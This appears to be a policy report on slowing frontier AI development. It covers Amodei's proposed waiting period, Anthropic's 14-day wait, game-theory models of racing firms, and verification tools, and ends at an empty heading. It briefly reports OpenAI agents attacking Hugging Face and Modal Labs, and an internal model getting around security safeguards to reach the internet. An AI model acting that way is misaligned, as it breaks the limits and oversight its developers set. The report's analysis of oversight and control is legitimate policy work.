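Amodei's November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require embedded evaluators, which answers Karpf's point about banks but not his point about pay. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. This would cover the unreleased models that outside tests miss. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could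 block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the fourth principle, the speed limit, in full. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI", the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, without forbidding the routine ways AI companies have used AI for years, such as writing code that filters training data. To separate the two, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

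The last principle, pacing the frontier, allows two methods. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second method because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer a cap on computing power. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model will inevitably depend on contested judgements. A waiting period avoids most of these judgements because it applies even to a model that passes every safety test.

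Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points, although he criticizes Anthropic's overall strategy.

### What Anthropic promised to do itself

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the company may use the model for safety and security work during that time. The rule does not stop the company from using older models to improve future ones, training another model, or selling the new one.

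Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next models from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants to use the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

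In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were now making the same move, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

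Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and says the 14-day wait may become longer. Anthropic could also shorten or end the wait without breaking a promise.

### A simple model of the wait

A small invented example shows what a waiting period can do. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model. That model then helps build its successor in two-thirds of the time, 80 days, and each later generation again takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The total time for an endless series of generations is

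120 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 120 / (1 − 2/3) = 360 days

An unlimited number of generations would therefore fit into less than a year. No real company could achieve this, because training runs and experiments take some minimum time, but people worry about this kind of runaway acceleration.

Now suppose the company must wait *W* days after finishing each model before anyone starts on the next. It finishes generation *n* on day

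360 × (1 − (2/3)^*n*) + (*n* − 1) × *W*

Each handover from one model to the next takes at least *W* days, no matter how quickly models are built, so at most about 365/*W* handovers can happen in a year.

| Wait | 3rd generation finished | 5th generation finished | 10th generation finished | Most handovers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | day 253 | day 313 | day 354 | no limit |
| 14 days | day 281 | day 369 | day 480 | 26 |
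| 60 days | day 373 | day 553 | day 894 | 6 |
| 90 days | day 433 | day 673 | day 1,164 | 4 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at first, when building a model takes months. By the tenth generation, building takes about three days, so the wait accounts for most of the time between generations. This is why Amodei compares it to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. The wait is the same length however fast progress is, so it also works without an estimate of that speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to settle whether a rule based on a doubling would apply.

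### Where the model is too optimistic

The previous model keeps working during the wait, although the table assumes that all work on the next model stops. In the example, the previous model works at two-thirds of the new model's speed, so in 14 days it does what the new model would have done in a little over nine. A 14-day wait therefore delays the company by less than five days per generation, and a 60-day wait delays it by 20.

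An older model can even finish building the next generation before the wait ends. Under a 60-day wait, the third model could build the fourth in about 36 days, but it can't start until the wait is over. The second model can build the fourth in 53 days, so it finishes before the third is allowed to start. The wait therefore limits how often a new model can take over the research from its predecessor to six times a year, but not how many models the company makes or how large each improvement is.

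Companies could also split one large improvement into several small ones. Suppose, for example, that the law requires a wait for any model that scores at least five points more than its predecessor on a capabilities index. Two successive models that each gain four points would both avoid the wait, despite a total gain of eight. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version of the rule that would prevent this. A company could use only models no more capable than those it had a fixed number of months earlier, however many small steps it had taken since.

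Both versions require someone to measure capability, and the measurements are imprecise. Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, could have been too low by almost as much as the invented threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the wait would also have a reason to make its new model look weak, as it would under a limit on pretraining loss. Regulators would still have an easier task than under a rule based on the speed of progress, because they would only have to decide whether one model is clearly better than another.

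The permitted uses also leave a gap. A new model might spend the 14 days looking for training tasks with faulty scoring, so that later models don't learn to cheat. That is safety work, but better training tasks also make later models more capable. An evaluator would have to judge whether the work was mainly for safety.

Finally, if the wait covered only Anthropic's own research and Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, another AI company could use the model for research immediately while Anthropic's researchers waited. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish internal waits from "uniform" ones, which also cover outside users.

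### Is two weeks long enough?

Researchers have estimated the delays with a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, in which research continues on older systems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to calculate how much later superintelligence would arrive, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a rough estimate for a different measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable.

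| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
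| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power | an intelligence explosion | about a year |

The figures are very uncertain, and since they all come from one research group or its model, they do not confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, four months is only about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote of an extra year or two.

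Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay is compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial", because they were judging different effects. Amodei was comparing six weeks with the lead that American companies have over each other, which is rarely more than a few months. Lifland was estimating when dangerous abilities will arrive. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods until January and then use them all in the delayed run, so the company can lose six weeks of its lead while dangerous abilities arrive only days later. This is a small-scale example of the overhang problem. Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the delay's effect, and the extra weeks for security are useful in any case.

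Supporters of the 14-day wait can reply that a short wait is practice for a longer one. Lifland himself calls it "non-negligible" and thinks the technique is worth trying. The wait would also have more effect as research speeds up, as the simple model shows. Lifland and romeo would ideally combine a wait with a cap on computing power, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later.

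But the wait also has to leave time for someone to examine the new model. METR's time-horizon tests take at least one or two weeks, so a 14-day wait is barely long enough for one set and leaves no time to act on a bad result. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A two-week wait can slow the feedback loop a little, but it gives outsiders almost no usable warning time. It also doesn't address Amodei's second reason for slowing down. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a company could still run such tests on the first day of the wait.

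### A voluntary promise from a newly public company

Anthropic announced these steps 11 days after its shares began trading in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares had recently fallen below their offer price of $83, but rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company also faced pressure over AI safety. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, instead of the recommended 60 to 90, to investors' demand for new models.

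The rise in the share price doesn't show that the promise was insincere. Investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or of fewer accidents, or reacted to something else that day. Delayed products and the loss of more than 100 people from core teams are also real sacrifices. But the promise hasn't been tested yet. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier unilateral commitments to pause, and it could do the same with a commitment it calls an experiment. Extending the pretraining delay in January while competitors release new models would be much better evidence of sincerity than the announcement.

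Karpf, writing about the September essay, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not design its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He prefers to rely on existing public authority, and mentions an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

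This objection is strong against the 14 days, a length Anthropic chose and can change, but weaker against the legal waiting period. A wait most sets back the company whose newest models speed up its research the most, and by late 2026 that may well have been Anthropic. Amodei also wants a public agency to control the length. He has suggested that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. Legislators who distrust him could adopt the idea but set the number of days themselves, write their own definition of a more capable model, and use publicly paid evaluators.

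### Rivals who do not have to wait

No other company has to follow Anthropic's rule. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither the delay nor the proposals oblige OpenAI to wait before using a new model in its own research.

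Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and market forces push the others to copy them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI has also agreed to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for this.

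Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once. It leads by building ever more capable AI, which pushes its competitors to do the same, and he considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also worries that job candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters in recruiting. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

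Practices may be more likely to spread if they delay companies less. In the simple model, with older systems still working, a 14-day wait delays a company by about five days per generation, which is manageable even if its rivals are only a few months behind. A 60-day wait delays it by 20 days per generation, so after three generations it is two months behind where it would have been and has perhaps lost its lead. Foreign rivals may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). But American companies are close enough to each other that one of them would take a serious risk by waiting 60 days alone, even if they would all prefer that everyone waited.

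## A game-theory model of rivals who could stop racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh, from MIT and Columbia, quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

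### Two firms and a shared disaster

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed. Each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's does. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever, and this risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

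The paper's main numerical example uses four rates. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at β = 0.25, disaster strikes at a rate of λ = 1, and firms discount future profits at r = 0.1. The paper does not fix a unit of time, but if we take it to be a year, a race ends in disaster after one year on average. The value of a firm's future profits, in years of current profit, is then:

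- 1/*r* = 10 if both firms stop now
- 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) ≈ 1.2 if both race forever
- 1/(*r* + λ + β) ≈ 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does

Both firms want to stop together, but stopping alone is worse for a firm than racing. If the disaster rate were below 0.5, the gain from continuing would exceed the risk, and a firm would keep racing even after its rival had stopped.

### Why fast news ends the race

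Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that the technology has become so risky that a firm racing alone would prefer to stop. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Competition can still take the technology further than a monopolist would, by up to 15% in one of the paper's examples, where better technology lowers production costs.

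If news arrives late, a firm that stops loses ground to its rival in the meantime and remains exposed to the disaster. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. In the main example, this happens when news arrives at a rate below *r*α/(λ − α + β) = 1/15 a year, an average delay of more than 15 years. The firms can tolerate such long delays because stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing and each is certain the other will follow.

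With faster news, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. Each firm would still like the other to stop first, because it can then improve its own technology until it learns that the other has stopped. But this advantage lasts only as long as the delay, so it shrinks as news gets faster, while the harm from another month of joint racing does not. The advantage becomes too small to justify holding out for long. If news is fast enough, the firms therefore overshoot the point where they would have stopped with instant news, on average, by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

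### What changes when firms distrust each other

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. This type could also represent a company that sincerely believed the risk was tiny, since it would behave the same way. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, and the results fall into three zones.

With low trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, either all rational firms stop at once or no firm ever stops, because neither is willing to go first. With high trust, going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on, so two rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever. The chance that they do is at most the square of a ratio, the threshold odds that a rival is rational divided by the actual odds. This limit is 25% if the actual odds are twice the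 threshold, and 1% if they are ten times the threshold.

A simplified example with invented payoffs shows how the speed of news matters. Each firm chooses one plan at the start and thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is rational. Each firm gets 100 if both stop now and 40 if both race. A firm that stops gets 10 if its rival races forever.

Two other payoffs depend on the speed of news. A firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped gets 50 with slow news, 75 with medium news and 95 with fast news, provided the rival is rational and has stopped. A firm that stops first gets 45, 70 and 90 respectively if a rational rival follows. The table gives the average payoff of each plan.

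| Speed of news | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 46 | 44 | 24 | 40 |
| Medium | 46 | 54 | 34 | 40 |
| Fast | 46 | 62 | 42 | 40 |

For example, stopping together gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, while waiting for slow news gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44, so with slow news, firms that have agreed on a date to stop will do so. With medium news, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof, so better monitoring destroys the agreement and neither stops. Going first is still worse than racing. With fast news, going first beats racing, so a rational firm will no longer race forever if its rival does.

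The same thing happens in the paper's main example when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the unit of time is again a year, firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If it takes between seven and 28 months, they always race. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than seven months. If firms put the chance that their rival is rational below about 5%, stopping first is never worthwhile, however fast news travels.

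These thresholds depend on invented rates, so they are a poor guide to how quickly real companies need news. But they suggest that companies should not expect steady gains from introducing monitoring a little at a time. Trust matters too, and a small unilateral step such as Anthropic's 14-day wait might build some. However, the wait is such a small sacrifice that a company that never intended to stop could also make it.

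### Measurement as a condition of a limit

A company that can see how fast its rivals are developing AI may have a reason to slow down. Measurement can therefore help even if it gives no early warning of a dangerous ability, because it lets companies keep to a limit without fearing that a rival is secretly breaking it. Clark draws a similar conclusion from *Racing to Ruin*. He thinks a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, and tools to verify both that information and the companies' actions.

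Time horizons for public models can't show whether companies are keeping an agreement, because a company could break it with models it has not released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this problem with a second game-theory model, in which firms can choose any speed and can resume after a pause. In it, safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm has models in use above that level. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

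A firm learns about its rival's new models only when the rival deploys them. Suppose the safe level rises at half the firms' top speed and models stay secret for six months. A firm that breaks the agreement can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The cheater keeps this lead even if the rival then races too, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

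The table applies the paper's formula to invented values to show the longest delay at which pacing can last. The safe level rises at half the top speed, α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.25, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The risk is constant whenever the leader is above the safe level.

| Risk per year above the safe level | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| below 12.5% | pacing can't last at any delay |
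| 13% | just under 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | pacing can last at any delay |

Small differences in the risk therefore change how much secrecy an agreement can withstand. Cotra and Denain found the February bend in figures that OpenAI's competitors had to wait nine months to see. That delay would be short enough to sustain an agreement at a risk of 15%, but far too long at 13%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside firms. Even with no delay, firms might race, because transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

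### Whether disclosure spurs rivals on

Publishing progress could also make the race faster. A company that learns it is behind may spend more to catch up, and one that learns how a rival got ahead can copy the method. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures despite this risk, for the sake of shared safety measures, while Anthropic gave the risk as its reason for redacting METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting a real downside and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

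The two companies were weighing partly different kinds of information. To slow down safely, rivals need to know how far a company has got and whether it is keeping to a limit. They don't need to know its methods, which would mostly help them race. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, so a company can protect its methods and still disclose something useful. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. OpenAI's loss curve also showed competitors that pretraining had started to improve quickly again, which hints at where to invest. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing sensitive information.

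*Racing to Ruin* can't show whether news of a rival's progress would speed up a race, because both firms advance at full speed until they stop. In the second model they can choose their speed, and under the pacing strategy a firm that is behind always races to catch up. This adds no risk in that model, because risk depends only on the leader's position and the leader may wait. In reality, a leader might respond to a faster rival by speeding up, and having several companies near the frontier could be dangerous. The worry about disclosure is therefore reasonable, but Pachocki's choice is easier to defend if publication leads to an agreement, since otherwise competitors get the information and nobody slows down.

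Companies could disclose less to their rivals by giving evaluators the full figures and letting them publish only whether each company is within the limit. This would work only if rivals trusted the evaluators. The companies would also all need to use a common measure, because loss per token is not comparable between them.

### How real companies differ from the model

At least three American companies are close to the frontier. With instant news and full trust, Fudenberg and Koh's argument works for any number of firms, not just two, because each knows that if it stops, the others will see this and stop one after another. Distrust is a bigger problem in a larger group. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are rational is 41%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model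 a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

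The assumption that everyone knows the risk is harder to defend. In the main example, a firm that believed the disaster rate was 0.3 instead of 1 would keep racing even if it saw its rival stop, because 0.3 is less than its gain of 0.5. Learning about rivals sooner would not change its decision, but convincing evidence of danger might. Uncertainty can also make firms more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments, but that the advantage of being first can lead them to deploy too early.

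Some risk may remain after development stops, since someone could still steal or misuse an existing model. In that case, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* stops once its annual gain from continuing falls below the annual increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current risk. Suppose continuing for a year adds two percentage points to the annual risk and the discount rate is 10%. If the current risk is 10%, the firm stops once its gain falls below 10% a year (0.02/0.20). If the risk is already 30%, it continues until the gain falls below 5% (0.02/0.40). Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. This effect suggests that companies should agree on a limit before their models become very dangerous.

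Real companies can also slow down without stopping, and can start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes these options and finds that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, that either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium when it is intermediate, and that racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In one intermediate case, two equal firms each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing. The threat to resume racing can sustain an agreement, but it also means that one suspected violation could end it.

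Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a government. In the example with invented payoffs, when news arrived at medium speed, waiting for proof was worth 54 and stopping together was worth 46. A penalty of 10 for failing to stop on the agreed date would reduce the value of waiting to 44, so rational firms would keep the agreement. A government could also stop a company that would never stop by choice, which trust between companies cannot do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that regulating resources, helping firms make binding commitments, merging firms or cautiously developing AI publicly can help in some circumstances. But a government can punish a company for secretly racing only if it finds out, so it needs much the same measurements as the company's rivals do.

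## What a slowdown led by governments would require

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt.

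### What the employees asked for

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter in full.

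The letter had 1,324 signers by August 2 (Willison, 2026), including Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. Both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The letter shows that many senior people are worried, but it isn't a survey of employees' views.

The letter's careful wording let people with different views sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger and objected that "security measures" would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. The signatures are therefore good evidence of support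 for having the option of a slowdown, but not for any particular way of using it.

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three states' AI safety laws replied in a letter that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They urged the companies to coordinate the pacing themselves, whereas the employees had asked the federal government to help develop the tools for it.

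### Pacing as an if-then rule

On August 6 the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank whose policy ideas Clark had discussed, published a detailed response to the employees. IFP found that the first claim, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, was uncertain but had some support. In one open-ended safety project at Anthropic, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

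Some of this evidence was out of date. IFP wrote that time horizons double roughly every seven months, although the METR update it cites had already reported a faster pace for recent models. In August, IFP also found little evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI progress in general, but METR's assessment of Anthropic three months later made such a speedup seem considerably more likely.

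IFP thought the employees' other two claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, relied more on qualitative arguments. It took seriously the risks that attackers would gain new abilities before defenders could prepare, that companies would lose control of their models, and that one company would gain great power by keeping its best models to itself.

It then defined "pacing" more precisely. The government and the companies would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and people from that research to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to keep jumps like Claude Mythos Preview from happening every day, not to stop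 them altogether.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for AI research, 30% to serve customers and 10% for safety work. After crossing a threshold, it moves a third of its research chips, half to safety work, which doubles the chips used for safety, and half to serving customers. By Greenblatt's formula, this would slow software progress by only 17% if the research labour stays the same. If AI does all the research, the labour also runs on the research chips, so progress would slow by a third.

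To halve its speed, the company would have to give up 79% of its research chips in the first case and 50% in the second. Moving chips can therefore help safety research a great deal while slowing progress only modestly. Moving them also slows progress more once research is highly automated, which is when IFP would use it.

IFP made 23 recommendations for preparing the option of a slowdown, but did not propose slowing anyone down in 2026. It chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if full automation never came. Governments would still have to settle several issues before a slowdown could work.

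### A trigger and an agency that can act on it

A slowdown needs a defined starting point. In early December 2026, no public threshold obliged an AI company to slow down. Anthropic had declared in November that its own threshold had been met, but it did not slow down as a result. OpenAI had proposed common limits without giving a number. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the US government's framework for testing new models includes a classified threshold. The public therefore cannot tell how close a model is to it.

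The idea of pausing AI development when tests find dangerous abilities predates today's models. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question did not define "sufficiently", and agreeing on a definition is the difficult part.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to write guidelines with companies and outside evaluators on unacceptable levels of risk, the human oversight that automated research needs, and how to move resources once a company crosses a threshold. IFP does not want anyone to commit to following the guidelines yet, because it sees most of the value in the planning itself. Waiting makes the guidelines easier to agree on, but it leaves the hardest decision,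 whether to follow them, until the emergency. The guidelines would then shorten the response time only if someone had the authority to carry them out.

CAISI would need more money and access for this role. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year, a staff of 184, a direct line to a senior official, and the right to place its people inside AI companies. These would mostly help CAISI gather information and give advice. On November 30, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law that would let the government block a dangerous training run, internal use or release.

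The US government had already limited the deployment of one model, Claude Mythos, according to IFP, and it did so without such a law. Such limits keep a model from customers, but they don't by themselves stop its developer from using it for research.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine those that refuse. These powers give the Commission influence over any company that wants European customers, but a company could withdraw its model from Europe and continue its research elsewhere.

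The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The vice president praised the administration's choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. These promises could help reveal and correct unsafe practices, but none of them limits how fast the companies can develop AI.

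### Data from inside the companies

Whoever decides when a slowdown should begin has to know what is happening inside AI companies. IFP lists information that would help, such as how much better internal models are than released ones, how often people review the work of AI systems, and how each company divides its computing power. Companies have to disclose very little of this.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only internally. Neither law requires companies to report figures on automated research. IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 does protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers, so a legislator might still learn of such a danger from an employee.

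Three federal bills would fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act from July 2026 would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act from May 2025 would protect more employees who report dangers.

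These bills would mostly produce reports about risks and incidents. A company whose research gradually tripled in speed without any accident might have little to report. IFP wants companies to publish data on their speed voluntarily and opposes requiring it by law, although it thinks the public interest in the data outweighs most concerns about trade secrets.

Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment suggest that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. Requiring companies by law to give such figures to a government agency in confidence would protect trade secrets better than publication would. CAISI staff inside the companies could also collect them, if the companies had no right to withhold them.

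### Permission for rivals to cooperate

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. Rivals who agree to produce less usually harm their customers, and courts may not accept safety as a defense. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the employees' letter. The state lawmakers' letter encourages companies to coordinate but gives them no protection from a federal lawsuit.

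IFP proposes legal protection only for sharing information about threats, mainly Chinese companies' attempts to copy American models by training on their outputs. The proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would provide some of this protection. As drafted, the bill would let a company use the protection only as a defence after being sued, and probably only after a long and expensive exchange of documents. IFP wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly.

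Even with that change, the bill would not clearly protect an agreement to delay a training run. Congress could pass a broader exemption for pacing, but would have to prevent companies from using safety meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. It would be simpler for the government to impose the same limit on every company, because companies obeying a law would not need to make an agreement with each other.

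### Checking what the chips are doing

Enforcing a limit on American companies might not require new technology. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough, since investigators can demand records and question employees. An agreement with China would be much harder to enforce. With today's tools, it would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" might then become a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors could more easily confirm that a data centre was switched off than that it was doing only permitted work.

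Researchers are working on four less intrusive methods. Power meters could indicate what kind of work a data centre was doing. Secure components inside chips could confirm facts about how the chips were being used without revealing the data. Inspectors could re-run a small sample of the work to check the company's report. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

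Re-running a small sample of jobs can expose false reports. Suppose 1% of the jobs in a data centre are forbidden and the company has misreported every forbidden job. If inspectors re-run 200 jobs chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 500 jobs it is over 99%. But this works only if the company has declared the data centre and recorded every job. IFP therefore also wants intelligence agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to look for hidden data centres.

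None of these methods was mature in August, and by IFP's count barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. Equipment is a large part of the cost, since one set of connected AI servers can cost more than $3 million. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest is a good way to find weaknesses before a real agreement depends on the technology.

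Project Vela, the US research programme for checking whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, is a precedent for investing early in technology to verify limits on AI. It doesn't show that the technology will work in time, because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one.

### Bringing in China

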